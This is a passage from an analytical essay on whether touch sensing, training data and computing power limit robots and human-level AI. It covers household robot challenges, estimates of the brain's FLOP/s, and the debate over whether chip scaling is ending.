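The simulated hand in *Tactile Genesis* learned by imitating a program that knew exactly where the object was, so it could not discover uses of touch that the program lacked. Threading a needle or feeling for a lump under the skin may require detail that the simulated tasks did not. Chung and colleagues found that sensing was the limit in one task, finding a hot ball among seven others of the same shape. The hand failed whenever the simulated sensors conducted heat as poorly as those on current robot hands.

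For ordinary handling, though, a robot seems to need far fewer than 17,000 receptors. The practical problems are covering the whole hand and keeping the sensors working. Yang and colleagues report that baseline readings changed when they replaced one of their cheap pads, so a program trained on one pad may misinterpret readings from the next.

### Fifteen household challenges

The roboticist Benjie Holson works closely with Brooks at the warehouse-robot company Robust.AI, and Brooks's essay quotes his account of what robots lack. In September 2025, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* proposed fifteen chores that Holson thought existing methods could not do, or could only just do. Those methods gave robots no sense of force at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and a precision of only one to three centimetres. Robots could already fold towels because these limits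 don't matter for that task. Holson filmed himself doing each chore and allowed robots ten times as long as he took, a limit that the woman with numb fingertips would have met easily.

He expected the hardest chores to take a year or a year and a half. Three months later, Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general control programs for robots, published *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). Moravec's paradox is the observation that many skills that are easy for humans are hard for machines. The company had adapted its latest model to eleven of the chores, though for one of them the robot used a tool that the rules forbid. Physical Intelligence did every chore in the table that has no note beside it.

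| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push open a round-knob door (IHMC Robotics) | Push through a self-closing door (open) | Pull open a self-closing door and go through |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt (open) |
| Tools | Clean a window | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Unlock a door with a key (stricter version open) |
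| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange by hand (open) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a sponge | Clean peanut butter off the gripper | Wash a greasy pan |

"Open" means nobody had claimed the medal when Holson published harder challenges in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*. The stricter key task requires the robot to take the key and use it with only one hand.

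Physical Intelligence's robots had cameras, simple pincer grippers and no force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson explains that they managed without force sensors because a camera on the wrist is close enough to the fingers to show the rubber bending and the object deforming, and the program learns to infer forces from those images. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera shows the knife bending and the bread squashing. Holson had chosen spreading and window-cleaning because he thought they needed force feedback, and keys and socks because he thought they needed many-fingered hands. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him as writing, "I was wrong on all those counts".

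This is the strongest evidence against Brooks's claim that visual data cannot be enough. Holson had set the test to expose the weaknesses that Brooks describes. But the robots succeeded in only 52 percent of attempts on average, which is too unreliable for home use, and Physical Intelligence acknowledges that they were often inconsistent. Other experiments with cameras alone have gone much worse. *Multi-Resolution Tactile Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that vision-only programs failed on tasks where a robot with several kinds of touch sensor had an average success rate of 80 percent after 30 demonstrations per task. Physical Intelligence's model probably did better than those programs because it had first learned from a large amount of other robot data.

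In April 2026, a robot from the Chinese company RobotEra peeled an orange by hand, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place* (2026). Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that this took 1 minute 47 seconds, and attributes the company's results to better training, visual attention and quick replanning rather than to touch. If these reports are right, robots have done thirteen of the fifteen chores.

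Holson's second set includes catching a thrown egg, separating the yolk using only the shell, opening a granola bar, throwing a yo-yo, and turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it. Several of these require speed as well as delicacy, so a robot can't stop to look at what its fingers are doing. He says robots have about "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer".

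### How much data robots need

Language models had the internet's text to learn from, and robots have nothing comparable. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He called the difference between that amount and the available robot data a "100,000-year data gap". Ten thousand robots working day and night would take ten years to record that much experience. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, so that they collect data while they work.

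The estimate shows how little robot data exists, but it is a poor measure of how much robots need. An hour of reading contains different information from an hour of washing pans, and a robot can start with what a model has already learned from text and pictures. LeCun's comparison between a child's visual input and the internet has the same weakness.

Measurements on single tasks are more encouraging. Li and colleagues kept their 150 robot demonstrations fixed and varied the number of human demonstrations recorded with the glove. Average scores on three tasks rose from 0 with no human recordings to 8 percent with 250, 29 percent with 500, 51 percent with 750 and 84 percent with 1,000. Training on the human recordings alone also gave a score of 0, because a robot cannot simply copy the movements of a differently shaped hand. Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of new data for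 most of the chores. An ordinary vision-language model trained on the same data, but without earlier robot training, succeeded at none of them.

More data does not seem to make touch redundant. *ViTacWorld* (2026) used a learned simulator to generate extra practice for a robot. After two rounds, the success rate of the version with touch rose 36.5 percentage points, from 43 to 79.5 percent, while that of the version with cameras alone rose 34.5 points. The version with touch was ahead on every task at every stage. Since both versions improved so much, a company with limited money might do better to buy data before sensors.

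Getting a robot to work in places it has not seen takes the most data. Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. Suppose a useful household robot has to learn 1,000 chores from nine hours of data each, and two such steps make it reliable in other people's homes. That would take 900,000 hours, or about 450 working years, which a company could pay a thousand people to collect in less than six months. If it takes four steps, the same thousand people would need about 45 years. Nobody knows which number of steps is closer, and the estimate ignores whatever the robot can transfer from one chore to another. In either case, the data could be collected with existing sensors.

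### Robots in late 2026

By November 2026, evidence that robots could do at least some factory work went beyond videos of single successes. Google DeepMind reported that month in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success in a proof of concept. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published the same month by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

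The factory result is a real advance over the 52 percent that Physical Intelligence reported eleven months earlier, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. It provides little evidence about fine touch, because car parts are mostly stiff, and Yang and colleagues found no benefit from touch with a rigid block. Even at the factory's 96 percent success rate, a worker who packs 1,000 parts in a shift would drop or misplace 40 of them, and someone would have to deal with each one.

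GPT-6.2 Astra's result is impressive for a different reason, since OpenAI did not build the model to control robots. But a simulated humanoid tests planning and movement much better than it tests touch. Contact is especially hard to simulate because the forces change abruptly whenever two surfaces meet or separate, so a program that does well in simulation could still crush a real strawberry. Abuelsamen notes that simulated objects often sink into each other when they should only touch, and that few researchers measure how far.

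After a humanoid robot beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, Brooks told Scientific American that people who see a machine do one thing well assume it has the general competence of a person who could do the same. His point also applies to packing car parts. It applies less well to Holson's chores, because a single general model, given a few hours of extra data for each chore, did ten very different ones that its developers had not chosen.

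Figure, which Brooks had named as one of the companies betting on video alone, has since adopted touch sensors. Its Helix 02 system, announced in early 2026, combines them with cameras in the palms, and the company credits both for its robot's finer hand movements.

### Robot bodies and robot brains

Researchers disagree about whether intelligence or hardware holds robots back. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence believe the bottleneck has been intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. They have an interest in saying so, because their company sells the intelligence, and Sequoia is one of its investors. Brooks, who has spent decades selling robots, thinks the hardware is a long way from ready. He points out that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, and that most factory robots still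 use two parallel jaws or suction cups.

Remote control can help separate the limits of a robot's body and sensors from those of its program. If a person can do a task by operating the robot remotely, its body and sensors are good enough for that task, and any failure to do it alone is due to the program. By this standard, the programs were the main limit on most of Holson's chores. A human operator had demonstrated each chore with the same cameras and grippers, but the robots then failed almost half the time. One customer's experience suggests the same. A business that uses Physical Intelligence's models to pack orders reports, on a page published by Physical Intelligence, that each new model improved speed and reliability. It still employs people who step in remotely when a robot gets stuck.

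Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, also places the hardest problem in the robot's program. Writing about the robot games of August 2026, he says that a robot must notice when something has gone wrong and work out what to do next. For example, a package may shift or a cable may lie at the wrong angle, so the original plan no longer works. Touch could help with this too, since a slipping object is often easier to feel than to see. The limits of sensing and software therefore affect each other, because a better sensor makes errors easier to notice and a better program gets more out of a poor sensor.

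The remote-control test is biased in the companies' favour, because operators choose tasks that suit the robot and have a lifetime of experience with touch. They know roughly how a wet glass will slip before the gripper closes on it. A program has to learn this, and learning it from cameras may be slow.

Nearly all the comparisons of touch and vision also involve robots that succeed between 15 and 90 percent of the time, which is below the reliability that matters to a buyer. Nobody has shown whether getting a robot from 96 percent to 99.9 takes touch or just more practice with cameras. If it takes touch, Brooks will have been right about commercial robots, even though he underestimated what cameras could do in a demonstration.

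Some failures come from a robot's dimensions rather than its sensing or intelligence. Physical Intelligence did not attempt the dress shirt, because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. The company plans to fix this in its next hardware.

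## How much computing does human-level judgement take?

The evidence from touch sensors and children's video mainly concerns the sensing version of the argument. Testing the compute version requires a figure for how many operations per second human-level judgement takes. Nobody can work that out from theory, so researchers estimate it from the human brain, the only system so far with human-level judgement in every field. Estimates for the whole brain run from about 10¹² FLOP/s, which a phone can manage, to more than 10²¹, which would take about a million AI data-centre chips.

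### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina because robot builders had already written programs that do similar work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, treated each of the million fibres leaving the retina as a detector that reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the scene, ten times a second. A robot-vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina would take:

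1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up from the retina gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. This estimate is rough enough that an instruction and a FLOP can be treated as equal.

The estimate depends on what one scales by. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he first counted switching operations in the brain and got 10¹². In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain are generally much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. Even the first figure seemed very pessimistic at the time, since AI laboratories had computers that did a million operations a second, and his adviser John McCarthy thought those were fast enough.

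Moravec checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because nobody had an independent reason to expect that fraction. Chess has also turned out to need much less computing than Deep Blue used. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as saying that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play far better than any human.

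A more serious problem is that the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It also anticipates motion, adapts to the light, and can signal that something expected is missing, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith notes in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), his report for the funder Open Philanthropy, for which he consulted more than 30 experts. Neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's cells would need some 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The brain is equivalent to between a thousand and a million retinas, depending on whether one scales by mass, neurons, synapses or energy. The resulting estimates go as high as 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith is very unsure about them because the networks may use far more operations than the job requires.

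### Carlsmith's estimate from synapses

Carlsmith puts more weight on counting the signals that pass between neurons, a method he explains in a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020). The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. A typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal. One FLOP is roughly enough to add a signal, weighted by the strength of its connection, to the receiving neuron's total, and the rest is a margin for complications. The total is therefore 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

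Neurons also contain proteins and genes that respond to experience, and other brain cells send signals. Carlsmith accepts that these may matter, but doubts that they add much to the total computing required. Processes inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the cell's signals, and most of the other mechanisms are slower or less precisely aimed than ordinary firing. If a change takes an hour, a computer does not have to recalculate it hundreds of times a second.

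The brain's energy use puts a tentative upper limit on its computing. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each FLOP corresponds to at least one erased bit, the brain does the equivalent of at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. An inefficient simulation of the brain could still use more, and Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive.

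Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do every mental task that a brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 percent. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. This kind of estimate can therefore show that a computer is powerful enough much more easily than it can show that one is too weak, which is what the compute version of the argument needs.

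The science behind these estimates is limited. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

*Thoughts on hardware* argues for a lower figure and gives a 75 percent chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run a system as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. Its main reason is that running the brain's methods directly should take much less computing than simulating the cells that carry them out. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, had a 3-megahertz processor. Imitating it perfectly took a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times as fast, but emulators good enough to play the games ran on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The principle is sound, but the amount of computing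 it would save for brains is a guess, and the essay openly gives no justification for its factor of 100.

### Dettmers's estimate

Dettmers, who now argues that chips are close to their physical limits, made a much higher estimate ten years earlier. Dettmers (2015) put the brain at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure, and concluded that superhuman AI was unlikely this century. He treats each neuron as a small neural network in its own right, because its dendrites, the branches that receive signals, can produce electrical spikes of their own. His calculation comes to:

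86 billion neurons × 200 firings a second × (10,000 synapses × 5 time steps) × (250 branches × 5 time steps) ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹

Dettmers's estimate includes time steps because a signal lingers in the cell. He reasons that people need roughly 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object, or about five frames of ordinary video. He calls the estimate a lower bound because it leaves out learning, proteins, genes and several kinds of signalling.

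Two of his assumptions produce most of the difference from Carlsmith. One is the firing rate, which is at least 200 times Carlsmith's. The other is that the formula multiplies synapses by branches, as if each synapse needed a separate calculation for every branch of the cell. But a synapse sits on one branch. A program could add up the signals on each branch and then combine the branches, which takes about 10,000 + 250 steps instead of 10,000 × 250. It could also keep a running total of recent signals, so it would not need to compare every past moment with every other. With those changes and one firing a second, the calculation becomes:

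86 billion × 1 × (10,000 + 250) ≈ 9 × 10¹⁴

The estimate is close to Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ partly by luck, because a step might well take more than one FLOP. But organising the sum differently and using a lower firing rate is enough to remove the millionfold gap, without any new discovery about neurons.

Dettmers's estimate is also uncomfortably close to the physical limit. A reader pointed out under his post that Landauer's principle limits the brain to about 10²² operations a second, and probably to several orders of magnitude less given likely inefficiencies. Dettmers's estimate is within a factor of seven of the 10²² limit, and he thinks the true figure is higher still.

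He anticipates the reply that better algorithms could do the same work with less computing, and calls it arrogant. He argues that brains use so much energy that evolution must have optimised them heavily. That is a fair reason to expect an efficient brain, but evolution had to build it from slow cells, and mostly for purposes such as finding food. His examples are also out of date. In 2015 he wrote that he could look at an unfamiliar plant and tell how much water and sunshine it needed, and that deep learning would not manage this for quite some time. General AI models now do it from a phone photograph, using a tiny fraction of 10²¹ FLOP/s.

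### A lifetime of computing

A 30-year life lasts about 10⁹ seconds. Multiplying an estimate of the brain's computing speed by that number gives the total computing behind an adult's judgement, which we can compare with the training compute of an AI model. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) uses speeds of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and gets 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, with a central figure of 10²⁴.

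For comparison, NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Ten thousand of them at full speed would do 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that some of those models advanced the frontier and some took well under that amount. The largest runs elsewhere are probably not much bigger. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives a best guess, with extremely wide uncertainty, that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

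| Estimate | FLOP/s | Total over 30 years | H100 chips needed to keep pace | Lifetimes in a 10²⁶ FLOP training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹³ | 10²² | a hundredth of one | 10,000 |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | a tenth of one | 1,000 |
| Carlsmith, central | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1 | 100 |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 100 | 1 |
| Dettmers | 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 1 million | a ten-thousandth |

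Dettmers's estimate implies that the companies would need 10,000 times as much compute to match one lifetime of learning. But they passed Carlsmith's central estimate long ago, and they could reach even his high one. Given the problems with Dettmers's calculation, the lower estimates look much more likely than his. If they are right, the compute half of premise 4 (that the necessary compute does not exist yet) is false for a single lifetime's worth of learning.

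By these estimates, leading models have had a hundred lifetimes of computing, yet they are still worse than people at some things. Erdil notes that they also train on far more data than a person takes in, so he concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for those skills. It clearly does not have better algorithms for everything, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them fairly accurately. The models' remaining weaknesses could instead mean that the estimates of the brain's computing are too low, and the comparison alone cannot rule that out. But Erdil's explanation, that the models lack the right algorithms, is much closer to LeCun's view than to the argument about hardware.

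A computer also needs memory, not just FLOP/s. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses stores one byte, as Moravec assumed, a brain holds 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 1,250 H100s. *Thoughts on hardware* argues that what a person has learned comes to no more than 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, which easily fits on one H100. These memory estimates differ by a factor of 8,000, nearly as much as Carlsmith's low and high figures for speed.

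### What evolution adds

A lifetime total counts only the computation after birth, when the brain already has a layout, a way of learning and some instincts. Evolution produced these over hundreds of millions of years. AI developers need some equivalent, and if they had to repeat evolution's search to get it, 10²⁴ FLOP would be far too low an estimate.

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, tried to allow for this in a 2020 forecast called "biological anchors". Astral Codex Ten's review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, explains the method. Cotra made several guesses at the compute needed to train AGI, here meaning AI about as smart as a human, and gave each a weight. She then estimated when developers would be able to afford that much. Her highest guess covered all the computing done by animal nervous systems throughout evolution, which was 10⁴⁵ FLOP according to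 the review. Others were based on training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting from seconds to years. Longer tasks need more compute because the network must run longer before it gets feedback on how well it did.

Erdil's argument about the genome is a reason to give the evolutionary guess little weight. At a byte per synapse, a brain holds more than 100,000 times as much information as the genome, so the genome cannot contain the strengths of the brain's connections, which correspond to an AI model's trained parameters. At most it can specify the network's design, its learning rule and some basic instincts, and the person has to learn the rest. Erdil therefore compares evolution to AI researchers' search for a good way to build and train networks, and a lifetime to a single training run.

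This seems right about what evolution passed on, but even a short recipe can take a million failed experiments to find. How much of evolution's work developers must repeat depends on how far they can replace blind trial and error with understanding, or with copying what people have already written down. Nobody has a good way to estimate this.

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks too late to most forecasters. The review attributes this to her estimate of growth in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra hardware. She expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to 600-fold and 140,000-fold increases. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which she acknowledged was the part of the model she had researched least. When John Crox put the newer growth rates into an updated version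 of the model by the researcher Tom Davidson, it gave 2030.

The correction doesn't test Cotra's guesses about how much compute AGI needs, and the 2030 date is only as good as those guesses. The guess based on tasks lasting seconds has already failed, because models now complete tasks that take people hours without having reached AGI. According to the review, the extreme guesses roughly cancel, so a brain-sized network trained on tasks of hours to days gives nearly the same date by itself. But two bad guesses can cancel by accident. Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors from the start and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. That had not happened by early 2026, though he was right that 2050 was too late.

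### Learning a judgement and making one

Training a model takes far more computing than running it once. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, roughly a billion times the 10¹⁰ FLOP it uses to classify a picture.

Language models also take far more computing to train than to answer a question. A model does roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If it uses 100 billion parameters per token, a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, as much as a brain does in a fifth of a second on Carlsmith's central estimate. If the model first reasons for 100,000 tokens, the total rises to about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 20 seconds of a brain's computing. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes as much computing as 500 billion of the short answers.

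A brain runs at about the same speed whether it is learning or using what it knows, so people divide their computing between the two very differently from language models. *Thoughts on hardware* estimates that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times lower for brains than for language models, and offers no good explanation. Every human doctor has to go through medical school, but developers pay to train a model only once and can then copy it for almost nothing. High training costs can therefore delay the first machine with good judgement, but they do little to delay further copies. Moravec predicted this arrangement in 1998, with big computers at a factory doing the learning and the results going into huge numbers of cheaper robots.

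### Processing video in real time

A machine that has to act in the world must process camera images as fast as they arrive, so it needs a minimum amount of computing power. Moravec collected the requirements of the vision programs of his day. Tracking a white line took a million instructions per second, following a road took 100 million, and finding three-dimensional objects in a cluttered bin took about 10 billion. Carlsmith gets the same number using EfficientNet-B2, a more modern image classifier. It uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and a person recognises about ten pictures a second, so matching that pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

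Naming objects is only a small part of seeing. As a more demanding case, suppose a video model with a billion parameters divides each frame into patches 16 pixels square and does two FLOP per parameter for every patch. A high-definition frame has about 8,100 patches, so at 30 frames a second the model needs about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Comparing the patches with one another roughly doubles that figure.

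| Task | Picture size | Pictures a second | FLOP/s | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name objects | 260 × 260 | 10 | 10¹⁰ | 1/100,000 |
| Name objects | 1,920 × 1,080 | 30 | 10¹² | 1/1,000 |
| Billion-parameter video model | 256 × 256 | 30 | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 1/67 |
| Billion-parameter video model | 1,920 × 1,080 | 30 | 10¹⁵ | all of it |

Chips rarely reach full speed, so the workload in the last row might need two or three of them. That is a lot of hardware to fit inside a household robot, but the robot could send its video to a data centre when a short delay does no harm. It could also look closely at only one small patch, as the eye does. The third row shows how much computing this would save. BabyZWM, the model trained on children's video, learned basic physics from pictures of the same size as those in that row.

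Training on all this video is also feasible. A person is awake for about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds in 30 years, and training on a frame takes roughly three times as much computing as processing it. For the most compute-intensive row, the total is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. A model 50 times larger would use the whole run. The estimate could be far too low, because it is unknown whether a billion parameters are enough for a good understanding of the physical world, but the obstacle would then be the size of the model rather than the amount of video.

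Yudkowsky has made the most extreme claim in the other direction. In remarks that *Thoughts on hardware* quotes, he says a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, the chip in the first section's ball-catcher. The essay expresses doubt, because even a few operations on every pixel would be too many for the chip. A clever program could skip most of the pixels, as the ball-catcher's did, but memory is harder to get around. The chip can address only 16 megabytes, which is very little room for everything an adult knows.

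### Moravec's paradox

Moravec thought the brain's computing was far better at some tasks than others, a difference that all these totals ignore. He wrote in 1988 that computers could easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old were difficult or impossible for them. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so he argued that people are superb at seeing and moving but overestimate how good they are at abstract thought.

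Erdil argues that a skill's evolutionary age alone doesn't explain how hard it is to automate, because communication is also old and computers exchange data far better than people do. He adds a second condition, that doing the task better must have greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. Unlike mathematics and programming, which meet neither condition, vision and muscle control meet both, so he expects the brain to have excellent algorithms for them and machines to take them over late.

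He also distinguishes the two groups by how much people vary in ability. Nearly everyone ends up about equally good at skills that evolution has strongly optimized, such as walking. A large gap between typical and excellent performers, given equal practice, suggests that evolution has barely optimized the skill and that machines will soon catch up. In December 2024 he expected abstract research, software engineering, digital art and parts of senior management to be automated early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated late. The results in earlier sections mostly fit these predictions. A general model chose AI experiments more efficiently than the experts it competed with, while the robots that did Holson's household chores failed in nearly half their attempts.

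*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay at normaltech.ai, objects that nobody has tested the pattern. A proper test would take a fair sample of all tasks and plot how hard each is for people against how hard it is for machines. Researchers instead remember the tasks that interest them, which leaves only those that fit the paradox. They ignore the thousands that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is, and the many that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts.

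The essay also gives reasons to doubt the evolutionary explanation. Moravec was thinking of 1970s programs that planned how to stack blocks, and such programs failed outside narrow, closed problems. Reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which may depend on the same ancient mechanisms as perception. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until about 2012, when deep learning suddenly made machines good at recognising objects. The main ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec published his book.

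The sampling objection is correct, so the paradox cannot support a precise forecast. The objection weakens Erdil's version less, because he compares jobs that people already do, which leaves out most of the tasks that are impossible or trivial for everyone. Vision is harder for him to explain, since it is much older than language, yet machines could label photographs accurately years before they could hold a conversation. He could answer that labelling is a small part of vision, and that in 2025 most models still did no better than chance at spotting physically impossible events in videos.

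The essay's warning about false comfort seems to me the most useful part for anyone who expects robots to be late.

 Holson knew the field as well as anyone, and robots still did most of his chores sooner than he expected.

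## Will hardware limits stop the growth of computing?

If the central estimates of the brain's computing speed are right, AI companies already have enough hardware to match a human lifetime of calculation many times over. They may still need far more, because those estimates could be too low and a machine might need a very large model to understand the physical world. If so, Premise 5 (that the missing sensors and compute will not arrive soon) depends on how long computing can keep growing. Dettmers thinks the growth is nearly over, and his December 2025 essay gives dates that people can check.

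### Why Dettmers expects the growth to end

A chip has to move data to its arithmetic circuits and then combine it. Smaller transistors make combining data much more efficient, but they help less with moving it, because the data still has to cross a distance. Dettmers illustrates this with caches, which store data near a processor's arithmetic circuits. Large caches are slower than small ones built with the same technology because they are physically further from those circuits.

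Memory speed can limit a language model far more than arithmetic speed does. Suppose a model has 50 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, and runs on a single H100. To write one token, the chip has to read all 50 billion bytes from memory, which takes about 15 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes a second. The 100 billion arithmetic operations take only a tenth of a millisecond. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99 percent of the time, and making them ten times faster would hardly speed up the model. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for everyone. With about 150 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading.

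Memory already fills almost all of a modern chip's area, according to Dettmers. He thinks a manufacturer could easily fit 10¹⁹ FLOP/s onto one chip, the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, but that nobody could supply data fast enough to use that much compute.

Dettmers also thinks that manufacturers have run out of easy improvements to GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). Since about 2018, he says, the gains have come from features that a manufacturer can add only once, such as fast memory close to the processor, circuits specialised for the multiplications in neural networks, and shorter number formats. A chip can move and multiply roughly four times as many 4-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers, but a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. The 4-bit format can be halved only twice more before it reaches a single bit. Dettmers, who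 is known for his methods for running models at low precision, expects any further change to improve either speed or memory use but worsen the other.

The last step in his argument is that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds five points to a model's score on a test. Fifteen more points then take a thousand times the compute. While chips were getting cheaper exponentially, developers could pay for each step with a fairly steady budget. If chips stop improving and the first step costs $10 million, the next two cost $100 million and $1 billion.

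Dettmers draws three dated conclusions:

- The performance of GPUs per unit of cost peaked around 2018.
- Scaling has "maybe one, maybe two more years" left, so it ends by about December 2027 at the latest.
- Gains from better racks, the cabinets in which dozens of chips work closely together, run out in 2026 or 2027.

He compares these limits to those on the brain, whose size depends on how much food a body can take in. This comparison is weaker than the rest of his argument, because a brain has to run on about 20 watts, while a company that wants more computing can build another power station. Limits on one chip matter less to a buyer who can afford a million of them, so his case depends heavily on how much buyers can spend.

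### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, replied to the essay a week later. He is also vice-president of kernels (the low-level programs that run on a chip) at Together AI, which sells computing to AI developers, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument.

Fu accepts that hardware has limits but thinks developers are far from reaching them. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20 percent of the arithmetic their chips could do. When finished models answer questions, the share is often below 10 percent. He expects better software and 4-bit training to recover much of the rest. He also notes that the models of late 2025 had trained on older chips, so their abilities were little evidence of what clusters of more than 100,000 new chips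 would produce.

Raising use of the same chips from 20 percent to 100 percent would give a fivefold gain, but only once. That is about one year's growth if training compute keeps growing four- or fivefold a year, as it has in recent years. Some of the capacity is also idle because of the problem Dettmers describes, since arithmetic circuits often wait for data to reach them. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), a debate between the two men, describes Dettmers as arguing from the difficulty of moving data and Fu as arguing that developers leave a lot of performance unused. Both can be right, but they disagree about how much of this waiting better software can remove.

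### The 2026 record

Chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that measures trends in AI. That rate would compound to about eightfold from 2018 to 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Dettmers's claim of a peak in 2018. Dettmers could answer that his claim excludes one-off features, such as the move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. That move can give a fourfold gain, so if the eightfold figure includes it, only about a twofold gain remains for everything else. He is wrong that buyers stopped getting more computing for their money after 2018, but he may be right that the gains came largely from one-off features. It will take another generation or two of chips to test this by seeing whether they keep improving now that 4-bit formats are in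 use.

His deadline for scaling is one year away, and so far there is little sign that growth is stopping. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of the institute's measurements, reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months.

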